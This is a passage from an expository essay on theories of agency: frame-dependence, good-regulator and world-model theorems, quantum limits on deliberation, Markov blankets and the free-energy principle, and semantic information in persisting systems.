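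On normativity, Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. We could even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, we need a principle such as simplicity or usefulness, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary. This is their strongest argument against identifying goals from behaviour alone. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that a cell's need to maintain itself sets its goal, whatever principle an observer prefers.

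A system is adaptive if its inputs influence its outputs. If it follows a fixed rule that produces a different action for each input, we can describe it as adapting or as always doing the same thing. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The remark also suggests that we can remove the ambiguity by specifying what a system is adaptive to, such as light or a change in the effects of its actions. We can then test the claim without making any further choices.

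Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They also suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, as Dennett's account implies. If that principle is sound, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary.

### Is agency like velocity?

Something can depend on a frame without being subjective. A cup on a moving train has a velocity of zero relative to the train and 30 metres per second relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. Abel and colleagues don't use this comparison, but it helps explain their claim. If agency works like velocity, two people using different frames may disagree about whether something is an agent and both be right.

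The comparison holds up to a point. Once we specify the goals, devices and weights in *Agents and Devices*, or the variables in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, anyone can check the answer. Some observers can even convert their answers into each other's with a simple calculation. In the corridor example, the ratio of G to D is about 4.6. An observer who began with even odds concludes that there is an 82% probability that the marker is an agent, while one who began with odds of nine to one against arrives at 34%. Because they agree on the ratio, each can calculate the other's answer from the other's starting odds.

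The comparison fails in other respects. We convert a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's by adding the train's velocity, but Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. In everyday mechanics, observers in all frames also agree on some quantities, such as how fast two cars are approaching each other, but nobody has shown that any measure of agency stays the same in every frame. Most importantly, velocity means distance covered per unit of time in every frame, whereas in Abel and colleagues' frames, the principle for recognising goals and the standard for adaptation partly determine what "agent" means. Two people who choose different standards may therefore be asking different questions rather than measuring the same property from different positions.

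Height is a closer analogy. Someone who is 1.85 metres tall is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and we can settle either claim with a tape measure. But which group to compare them with depends on why we want to know.

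## Whether an agent must contain a model, and whether a quantum system can build one

Barzegar and colleagues call modelling the hallmark of agency, so by their definition a system with no model of its surroundings isn't an agent. Writers on embodied and enactive cognition deny that simple agents represent anything. They explain behaviour by the activity of a whole body in its surroundings.

A simple cart shows why someone might deny that an agent must contain a model. It has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor of the opposite wheel, so that more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns left, towards the lamp. The cart finds lamps reliably, but no part of it records where the lamp is or predicts what will happen next. Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles of this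 kind in the 1980s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without any learned representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts his proposal.

Barzegar and colleagues consider a version of the objection that also applies to animals. In this version, a perceiver anticipates what is coming through bodily skills and a readiness to act rather than through beliefs, so the agent is itself a model of its world instead of containing one.

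They reply that they can stay neutral. The part of an agent that does the modelling may be its brain, if its neurons' activity covaries with outside stimuli (changes along with them in a regular way), or its body, if the body's activities do. The speed of the cart's wheels covaries with the light, so on this reply even the cart has something that could serve as a model.

The reply meets the objection by relying on covariance, which is a weak requirement. The mercury in a thermometer covaries with the temperature, and a flag covaries with the wind. Covariance also holds in both directions, as does resemblance, which Barzegar and colleagues reject as an account of representation for that reason. They therefore need their other conditions, that the system organises what it receives and uses the result in later interactions. An embodied theorist could accept all of this about the cart and object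 only to the word "model".

The word "model" means more when a system has to deal with something absent. A chess program evaluates positions that may never occur, and its internal states can't covary with positions that don't occur. Barzegar and colleagues say that the modelling part of an agent can also construct hypothetical situations, but covariance doesn't explain how. The dispute is therefore substantial for the chess program, though mostly verbal for the cart. Several theorems address which tasks a system can't perform without a model.

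### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Suppose the weather can be mild, cold or freezing, a regulator sets the heating to low, medium or high, and the indoor temperature depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which here means that the indoor temperature varies as little as possible.

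Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to cold weather with the medium setting and sometimes with the high one. If the two settings lead to different temperatures, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always using the same setting. If they lead to the same temperature, switching between them is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state of the weather. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to responses as a model.

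The theorem proves less than its title suggests. It applies only to the simplest of the best regulators, because one that chooses at random between two equally good settings does just as well. The mapping can also be trivial, as Richens and colleagues point out. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather when the heating is off, the best regulator always leaves it off, and this "model" contains no information about the weather. Low entropy is also a strange standard, since a regulator that kept the house at exactly 45 degrees would meet it perfectly. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no animal has.

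### A version for embodied agents

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different theorem that doesn't need these assumptions. In its set-up, an agent's internal state x determines its action. The action changes the environment's state y and produces a sensor reading, which changes x. An observer decides which combinations of x and y count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

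For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat's sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "mild" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat turns the heating on at "cold", turns it off at "warm" and leaves it unchanged at "mild". If the good temperatures are 19 to 21 degrees, the following four combinations form a suitable R.

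| Thermostat | Temperature now | Temperature next | Reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Mild | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Mild | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

We can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. In state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the thermostat is on, we attribute to it the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and when it is off, that the temperature is 20 or 21. These beliefs change much as a person's would, but they can be less precise. Someone who knew that the heating was on and the temperature was 19 or 20 would expect 20 or 21 next, and would conclude from a reading of "mild" that it was 20. The thermostat stays on after that reading, so the belief we attribute to it is still "19 or 20". This belief is true but omits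 some of the available information, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way.

They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way, with beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. Because the agent and environment never leave R, any environmental state that the agent considers possible leads to a state that it will still consider possible at the next step. Conversely, if the beliefs are consistent, the same reasoning gives a set that the system never leaves. The good combinations may also concern the agent's own state, such as its body temperature, so even an organism that regulates only itself can be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

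A drawback of this generality is that the theorem covers even systems whose beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it is always that its surroundings are in R, and this is always true. The theorem also covers a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and it covers the light-seeking cart wherever the cart regulates successfully.

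Since the theorem is an equivalence, having a model in this sense adds nothing to being a good regulator, so it can't be an extra condition that separates agents from doorstops. The degree to which a system's beliefs depend on its state might separate them, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of that. They also hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, because the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the set R. Theorists of embodied cognition have little reason to object to a model of this kind.

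### What general competence requires

Richens and colleagues use "model" in a much stronger sense. For them, a world model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A planner could use such a model to simulate the world. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions are available, and the probabilities never change. The agent can observe the state fully and can get from any state to any other.
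- The agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. It always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

They then prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out the probabilities. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

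|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7, but we don't know this probability. We ask the robot to raise one arm and then press the button ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 65%, so a competent robot raises its right arm. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so it raises its left. We can infer from the switch that seven openings out of ten is typical, so the probability is about 0.7.

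For goals with 101 sub-goals and p = 0.7, the formula gives an error of at most 0.065 if the robot always does as well as possible. If its chance of success can be as low as half the best possible, the limit rises to 0.092. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal a good model if its goals are long enough.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth they tried, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

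A second theorem limits this result. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing useful about any particular probability if its goals concern only the immediate effect of one action. Such an agent doesn't need to know the probabilities. For example, a robot that wants a door open at once only has to press the better of two buttons, and it makes the same choice whether the buttons work 70% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%.

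The theorems support each side, but for different agents. The cart pursues a single goal by responding to the light currently reaching it, and the proofs do not imply that it has a predictive model. A robot that can carry out almost any long sequence of instructions must have one, at least in the sense that its behaviour contains the information in such a model. Minimal agents are more like the cart, so the theorems are a poor argument for including models in a minimal definition of agency.

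*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, as long as δ is less than one half. Oddly, the theorem implies that an optimal agent "knows" the probabilities even if every state of the world looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states and not to what the agent observes, so the agent can achieve a goal by wandering at random, without noticing. It only has to bet correctly at the start. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

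### The lookup table

Someone could in principle build a competent agent as a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history. The theorem would still apply, because it concerns only which action follows each goal and history. We could extract the probabilities from the table's entries, although nothing inside the table makes a prediction. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

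Adlam and colleagues argue that no realistic agent could work from a lookup table. For example, the choice between walking to work and taking the bus depends on the weather, the reliability of the bus, how late you are and what you are carrying. With 20 relevant yes-or-no facts, the table needs about a million entries, and with 100 it needs about 10³⁰. The table also has no entry for a situation nobody foresaw. The agent can then only interpolate from similar cases, which works badly when the facts interact. An agent that represents how rain affects walking can handle the new case.

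This argument about resources gives good reason to expect complex agents to have working models, but it doesn't show that a system with an impossibly large table would fail to be an agent. Adlam and colleagues also cite Richens and colleagues as showing that a sufficiently trained neural network must in effect use a causal model. That overstates the theorem, which doesn't cover how the network uses the information. Richens and colleagues even argue that handling new goals in a fixed environment doesn't require knowing the causal relations between things that happen at the same time.

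### Why a quantum agent can't copy what it finds

Adlam and colleagues ask whether a purely quantum system could meet their three conditions for agency, which are modelling the world, comparing actions and reliably performing the best one. They call a system purely quantum if its quantum state evolves without collapse or decoherence, the process by which contact with many other particles makes a system behave classically.

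The state of a qubit has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A test for 0 succeeds with probability |α|², and a test for 1 with probability |β|². The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis, a set of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. One of the many other bases consists of |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

A purely quantum system evolves linearly. If an operation turns |0⟩ into A and |1⟩ into B, it turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into αA + βB. The no-cloning theorem, which says that no operation can copy every unknown quantum state, follows in a few lines:

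1. Suppose a machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit, so that |0⟩|blank⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|blank⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩.
2. By linearity, the machine turns (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|blank⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.
3. Two real copies would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.
4. The two results agree only if α or β is zero, which means that the qubit was in state |0⟩ or |1⟩ to begin with.

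A machine can therefore copy the states of one basis, but not superpositions of them.

Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent needs copies at two stages. One is building a model, which requires the agent to copy information from its surroundings. A quantum agent could instead swap the state of an outside system into its own memory, but that state would then no longer be outside, so a model of it would be useless for deciding how to act in its surroundings.

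The agent also needs copies to deliberate. To compare walking with taking the bus, it has to run its model once for each option. This copying is easy to overlook on a classical computer, because a program can read the same stored number repeatedly. But a calculation on an unknown quantum state uses the state up. The agent can get the state back only by undoing the calculation, which also erases the answer. Running both simulations in superposition doesn't avoid the need for a copy, because the combined result doesn't show which outcome came from which action.

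The argument assumes that a model of a quantum state must be a copy of it, but ordinary models are partial. A weather forecaster, for example, records only a few facts about the atmosphere. The machine in step 1 can similarly record whether a qubit is 0 or 1. If the qubit is in a superposition, however, the record becomes entangled with it, so neither has a definite state of its own. Adlam and colleagues say that such a record can't support deliberation in a purely quantum system, for the same reasons as before.

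### Choosing the better action

If the surroundings contain as many identical copies of the unknown state as the agent needs, the agent can simulate every action. Adlam and colleagues argue that it still can't choose properly.

In one of their examples, the agent's goal is to put a qubit into state |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a separate copy and uses the results to control what it does to a third. If leaving the qubit alone gives 0 and flipping it gives 1, the agent leaves the third copy alone. If the results are reversed, it flips the third copy. If both results are the same, it performs a mixture of the two actions. This works perfectly when the copies are all |0⟩ or all |1⟩.

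Suppose, however, that each copy has a 75% chance of passing a test for 0. Leaving it alone is clearly better. By linearity, the circuit follows all four verdicts at once, with these weights:

| Result of leaving | Result of flipping | Weight | What the circuit does | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/16 | A mixture | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 9/16 | Leaves | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Flips | 1/4 |
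| 1 | 1 | 3/16 | A mixture | 1/2 |

The overall chance of ending with 0 is 0.625, so the agent would have done better not to deliberate. The third copy also becomes entangled with the other two. Adlam and colleagues prove more generally that no circuit of this kind can always pick the better action and apply it cleanly.

Adlam and colleagues' proof covers circuits that try each action on one copy. An agent with unlimited copies could try each action on ten, count the zeros without measuring them, and let the larger count control what it does next. In the example, the count favours leaving with a probability of 98.6%, and more copies would bring this as close to certainty as we like. Some weight would always remain on the wrong action, so linearity rules out a perfect choice. But Adlam and colleagues explicitly require only that an agent choose reliably, not that it succeed every time. The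 stronger obstacle is therefore no-cloning, which prevents the agent from making the copies itself. They admit that surroundings full of identical copies are unrealistic.

### Approximate copies

The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies, but physicists know how to make imperfect ones. They measure a copy's quality by its fidelity, which here is the probability that it passes a test for being in the original state. The best machine that makes M equally good copies of any unknown qubit gives each a fidelity of (2M + 1)/(3M).

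| Copies made from one original | Fidelity of each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| Very many | 0.67 |

A state picked at random has an average fidelity of 0.5. Keeping the original and picking the second "copy" at random therefore gives the pair an average of 0.75, not much below 0.83. The more actions an agent compares, the worse its copies become.

Adlam and colleagues then tested four circuits on 26 different states, spread fairly evenly over all the possible states of a qubit. In each case the goal was |0⟩, and they gave the circuit either perfect copies or imperfect ones made from a single original. These are the fidelities of the final state to the goal:

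| Actions tried | Average with perfect copies | Worst | Best | Average with imperfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only, leaving the qubit alone if that fails | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Leave or flip | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Leave, flip or a Hadamard operation, which turns 0 into + | 0.694 | 0.436 | 0.927 | 0.694 |
| Leave or one of three other flips | 0.659 | 0.448 | 0.770 | 0.658 |

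Imperfect copies hardly lower the average, because they are entangled with each other and the circuit uses the correlations. Adlam and colleagues add that the agent then isn't comparing separate models. A circuit that tries one action also does as well as one that compares two.

Adlam and colleagues describe an average of about two thirds as only slightly better than the 0.5 of a random state. This is a little harsh, because even an agent that always made the right choice between leaving and flipping would average only about 0.74 on these 26 states. For many of them, neither action works well. The simple circuits therefore achieve about 70% of the possible improvement over a random state. They leave open whether someone could design better circuits.

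### Why decoherence restores agency

An agent that knows its environment's preferred basis can use the machine from step 1 of the proof to make any number of copies, because the machine perfectly copies every state the agent encounters. Its circuit can then choose the best action every time.

Decoherence provides such a basis. Air molecules and light constantly strike a chair and carry away information about where it is. As a result, we never find the chair in a superposition of two distant places, and many observers can record its position without disturbing it. The same process generally gives other large objects fairly definite positions. The result doesn't rule out agents in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function never collapses, because decoherence occurs there too.

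Quantum computers depend on the classical world in a similar way. Their users prepare the input and read the output in the same known basis. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a quantum computer would do badly if it had to deliberate about unknown states taken directly from a quantum environment.

They raise a related difficulty for Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If the brain deliberates in quantum states, it can't make the copies unless it knows the basis in which its information arrives. But if it knows the basis, it can deliberate as a classical system would, and the quantum part seems redundant. The theory doesn't say where deliberation happens, so its defenders could place it in the classical part of the brain. They would then have to explain how the classical and quantum parts exchange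 information.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to less demanding definitions of agency. Adlam and colleagues say that a single calculation needs no copying, so a purely quantum system can perform it exactly. A qubit that has recorded whether another was 0 or 1 can also control what happens in the next interaction, which is roughly what Barzegar and colleagues require of a minimal agent. The argument does apply to their more complex agents, which simulate several possible futures. Rovelli's agents that make choices can't be purely quantum either, but for a thermodynamic reason. Their choices are irreversible, whereas a purely quantum system's evolution is in principle reversible.

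### Agents in interpretations of quantum mechanics

Barzegar and colleagues propose sorting the interpretations that make quantum states relative by the kind of agent they need.

| Interpretation | What a quantum state is relative to | Agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr's | A classical measuring arrangement | None |
| Pragmatist views, such as Richard Healey's or that of Časlav Brukner and Anton Zeilinger | A suitably complex physical system, in a certain context | One defined in physical terms |
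| QBism | A subject with personal experiences | A much richer one |
| Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics | Any physical system | None beyond a system that interacts |

Barzegar and colleagues think their definition fits the pragmatist views best. Unlike QBism, it doesn't require personal experience, and it excludes some of the systems that can be observers in relational quantum mechanics. But they are willing to count a single electron as an agent, which weakens the second contrast, because the relational view allows such simple observers and the pragmatist views do not. They also suggest that if quantum probabilities are Bayesian, only agents that use Bayesian probabilities could be observers, which would be a much higher standard than their minimal definition sets.

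Brukner argued in *Qubits are not observers* (2021) that the relational view counts too many systems as observers. Suppose two qubits interact and end up in the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. This state is identical to (|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩)/√2, so we could equally say that the second qubit has recorded whether the first is 0 or 1, or that it has recorded whether the first is + or −. No qubit can have definite values for both properties at once. Brukner concludes that a description relative to a qubit can't be knowledge in the usual sense. A laboratory instrument doesn't raise this problem, because the design of the experiment determines which property it measures.

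Andrea Di Biagio and Rovelli replied in *Relational Quantum Mechanics is About Facts, Not States* (2021). On their view, the basic elements of the interpretation are facts, which are the values that a system's properties take relative to another system when the two interact. The interaction determines which property takes a value. The entangled state is only a tool that a third system uses to predict its own future interactions, so the state's ambiguity doesn't make the facts ambiguous.

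This is a reasonable defence of the interpretation, but it also separates observers from agents. A fact can hold relative to a qubit without the qubit knowing it or being able to use it. Brukner's argument and that of Adlam and colleagues both depend on the lack of a preferred basis. Without one, it is unclear what a qubit has recorded, and a quantum agent can't copy what it finds. Relational quantum mechanics doesn't need such a basis because its observers don't have to deliberate, but QBism does, because it treats quantum states as guides to what an agent should expect when it acts, and an agent must be able to reuse information to compare its options.

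## Whether physics can fix an agent's boundary and goals

Decoherence gives a chair a fairly definite position whether or not anyone is interested in it. But it doesn't determine an agent's boundary or goals, and the definitions of agency differ on what does.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent sets its own boundary and norms by maintaining itself. In the view that descends from Dennett, an observer supplies the boundary and norms, and Abel and colleagues make them part of a frame. Barzegar and colleagues let the boundary vary with perspective and don't require the simplest agents to have goals.

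A calculation could help settle whether physics fixes an agent's boundary and goals. If the equations that govern a region were enough to show where its agents are and what they aim at, the answer would not depend on the observer's choices.

### Markov blankets

One candidate for a calculable boundary comes from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from what is outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. If i stands for the inside, e for the outside and b for the blanket, then

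p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

A heating system provides a small example. The arrows show which variables directly influence which:

outdoor temperature → thermometer → controller → flame ← gas pressure

Suppose the thermometer correctly reads "cold" or "warm" 90% of the time. The controller calls for heat 80% of the time after "cold" and 20% of the time after "warm". If we know only that it is cold outside, the probability of a call for heat is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If we know only that it is warm, it is 26%. But once we know that the thermometer reads "cold", the probability is 80% whatever the weather, so the reading screens off the controller from the weather.

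In a network like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The controller's blanket is therefore the thermometer, the flame and the gas pressure. The pressure is included because either low pressure or the controller could explain a low flame, so if the flame is low and the pressure is normal, we can infer that the controller turned the flame down. A blanket need not resemble a physical casing, since this one includes the pressure in a pipe and leaves out the controller's plastic box.

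Every set of variables in such a network has a blanket, though the blanket sometimes includes nearly all the other variables. Physical influences also travel through space, so the history of what happens at the surface of any region separates its interior from the rest of the world. In this sense, the front half of a cat has a blanket, just as the whole cat does. Blankets therefore can't identify the boundaries of agents without a further criterion for choosing the right ones.

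### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that a system's persistence fixes its boundary and goals. His free-energy principle concerns systems that keep returning to a characteristic range of states, as a human body keeps returning to about 37°C. According to the principle, anything that persists in this way while remaining distinct from its surroundings has a boundary called a Markov blanket, made up of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Friston also claims that the system's internal states behave as if they were inferring the causes of what happens at the blanket.

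The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each state of the blanket goes with a certain distribution of external states and a certain average internal state. Suppose that for each unit by which a cell's receptor activity exceeds its normal level, the sugar outside is on average two units above normal and a protein inside is on average half a unit above normal.
2. We can then treat the protein as encoding a belief about the sugar. A protein level one unit above normal encodes the belief that the sugar is about four units above normal. Let qᵢ(e) be the belief that internal state i encodes.
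3. The free energy of the system is F = −ln p(i, b) + D. The first term, called surprise, is large when the system is in an improbable state. D measures how far the belief qᵢ(e) is from the correct distribution p(e | b), and it is never negative. (This free energy is a statistical quantity and not the thermodynamic one.)
4. A system that keeps returning to its probable states keeps its surprise low on average. If D also stays close to zero, the system keeps F low. Statisticians reduce F when they want to approximate Bayes' rule, so the system looks as if it were inferring what is outside it and acting to keep its own states probable.

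The same construction supplies goals by treating the states a system usually occupies as the states it prefers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe how models based on the principle represent desires as prior probabilities of observations. A simulated agent wants cheese in the sense that its model gives observing cheese a high prior probability. This represents a goal but doesn't explain where it comes from. In their maze example, the researchers themselves vary the agent's model and preferences. In nature, how often a system occupies a state is a doubtful guide to whether that state is good for it, because someone with a chronic illness may spend most of their life in a state they badly want to leave.

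### Do persisting systems have blankets?

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that publications on the principle define the blanket in ways that aren't equivalent. Requiring that the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other is different from requiring that they be statistically independent once we know the blanket's present state.

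A controller with a memory shows the difference. Suppose cold and warm days are equally likely, and the weather stays the same for several hours. The thermometer takes a new reading every hour, with a 90% chance of being right, and the controller stores the previous one. The weather still affects the controller only through the thermometer. If the present reading is "cold", the probability that it is cold outside is 90%. If the stored reading is also "cold", the probability rises to almost 99%, and if the stored reading is "warm", it falls to 50%. The controller therefore holds information about the weather that the thermometer's present state doesn't contain. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Biehl argued in a 2022 commentary that the whole history of a system's sensors and motors generally separates its inside from its outside, but their present state rarely does. This is awkward for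 a theory of agents, because a useful memory prevents the present state of the sensors and motors from being a Markov blanket.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also gave counterexamples to the original mathematical statement of the free energy principle. They showed that where the statement does hold, the encoded belief must equal the correct distribution, and concluded that the interpretation in terms of inference is not sufficiently justified. They added that these problems don't rule out the general idea. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that the criticisms concerned an early formulation. They also discussed which kinds of circulating motion are compatible with a blanket and how exact inference differs from approximate inference.

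In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley examined the simplest systems to which the principle might apply, in which noise disturbs variables that influence each other weakly and linearly. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and only in systems without the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal in living things. They also found that step 2 of the argument, where the belief depends on the average internal state for a given blanket state, treats the change in this average as the average of the changes. This isn't generally true, because a system's internal state also depends on its past interactions.

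Conor Heins and Da Costa responded by deriving exact conditions under which a lack of direct influence does produce a blanket, for systems with bell-shaped long-run distributions. Dalton Sakthivadivel has argued that approximate blankets become common in very large systems whose parts each interact with few others. This would let the principle apply broadly, whereas it would miss many living things if blankets were rare. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one tells us little about which systems are agents.

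In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors distinguish "Pearl blankets" (named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl), which are features of a statistician's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its world. The mathematics only provides Pearl blankets, so getting to Friston blankets requires additional philosophical assumptions. Maxwell Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the free energy principle is a consistent tool for modelling physical systems as if they were modelling their surroundings, and that using it properly doesn't confuse a model with what it describes. This answers the charge of confusion but gives up the stronger claim that a system draws its own boundary, since a tool for describing systems doesn't show that.

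López-Díaz and Gershenson add that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have the kind of steady-state description the principle uses. In their view, the task is to explain which of these systems regenerates its own organisation and depends on doing so.

Experiments on cells could test at least part of this dispute. Biologists would record what happens over time at a cell's membrane and to some of the molecules on either side, then check whether the inside and outside are still correlated after accounting for the membrane's history. They would also need to repeat the test with other boundaries, such as one through the middle of the cell. If the two sides of those boundaries were also uncorrelated after the same adjustment, statistical independence would not be what makes the membrane special, and the fact that the cell produces its membrane would be a better explanation.

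### Patterns that move

A Markov blanket usually consists of a fixed list of variables, which suits a wall-mounted controller better than a bacterium. A bacterium replaces its molecules and moves around, so no fixed list of particles or region of space identifies it for long. It might also have been somewhere else, or never have existed. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation in dynamical systems* (2016), Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani argue that any physical representation of agents has to allow for all this. They propose starting with integrated spatiotemporal patterns, which are sets of events at particular places and times that are more likely to occur together than they would be if their parts were independent.

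If we divide a pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity to calculate is

log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) …)]

The pattern is integrated if the result is positive however we divide it. Suppose a spot of light starts on a random square of a ring of ten and moves one square clockwise at every step, while a lamp nearby flickers at random. The pattern "square 4, then square 5, then square 6 is lit" has a probability of 1/10, and so does each of its parts. Dividing it into two parts always gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and dividing it into three gives about 6.6, so the pattern is integrated. If we add "and the lamp is on" to the pattern, separating the lamp from the squares gives zero. The test therefore excludes the lamp but includes a different square at each step, as it should for something that moves.

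The example also shows two limitations of the test. If the spot always started on the same square, every event in the pattern would be certain and the result would be zero, even though the spot would move in the same way. The pattern's boundary therefore depends on the range of starting conditions as well as on the laws of motion. The test also accepts too much. Adding "and square 7 is dark at the start" leaves the pattern integrated, because a spot on square 4 makes it certain that square 7 is dark. The smallest result is then only about 0.15 bits, but still positive. A theory of boundaries would need a rule for choosing among many overlapping patterns and a way to separate agents from rolling stones, which also form integrated patterns. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani present these patterns only as building blocks for a definition of agents.

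### Information that a system needs to persist

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a measure that explains how an act can go wrong, which neither blankets nor patterns do. The measure is based on the information a system needs to continue to exist. Syntactic information is any correlation between a system and its surroundings, and semantic information is the part of it that causally affects whether the system persists.

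To find it, we scramble some of the correlations, let events take their course and see whether the system fares any differently. For example, rocks last just as long if we swap them between fields. A hurricane also survives about as well if we move it to another warm sea under a cool atmosphere. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where will probably starve if we move it to a different forest.

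The definition has the following parts:

- The viability function V measures how far a system still exists after a time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of its possible states, because a system can function in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its matter, and it can't reliably stay within them if its entropy is high.
- The value of the information is the system's viability minus the viability it would have had with all the correlations scrambled.
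- To scramble only some of them, we group states of the environment together and remove the system's ability to distinguish between states in the same group.
- The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of information that we can leave in place without changing the system's viability.

Suppose food is at site A or site B with equal probability, and a forager has time to visit only one. It knows where the food is and has another 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that are irrelevant to its survival. If it eats, it ends up in a single orderly state with an entropy of zero. If it doesn't, it decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states, with an entropy of 10 bits. If we scramble all of its information, it finds the food half the time. Its entropy is then six bits, which is one bit for the uncertainty about whether it ate plus half of the 10 bits.

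| Forager | Final entropy | Final entropy after scrambling | Value of the information | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the food | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| Goes to the other site | 10 bits | 6 bits | −4 bits | 1 bit |
| Finds food at both sites | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The forager that goes to the food has 1,001 bits of syntactic information, but only one is semantic. We could scramble the other 1,000 without affecting the forager. The forager in the second row would do better with no information, so the information it has is of negative value. This is how Kolchinsky and Wolpert account for misrepresentation.

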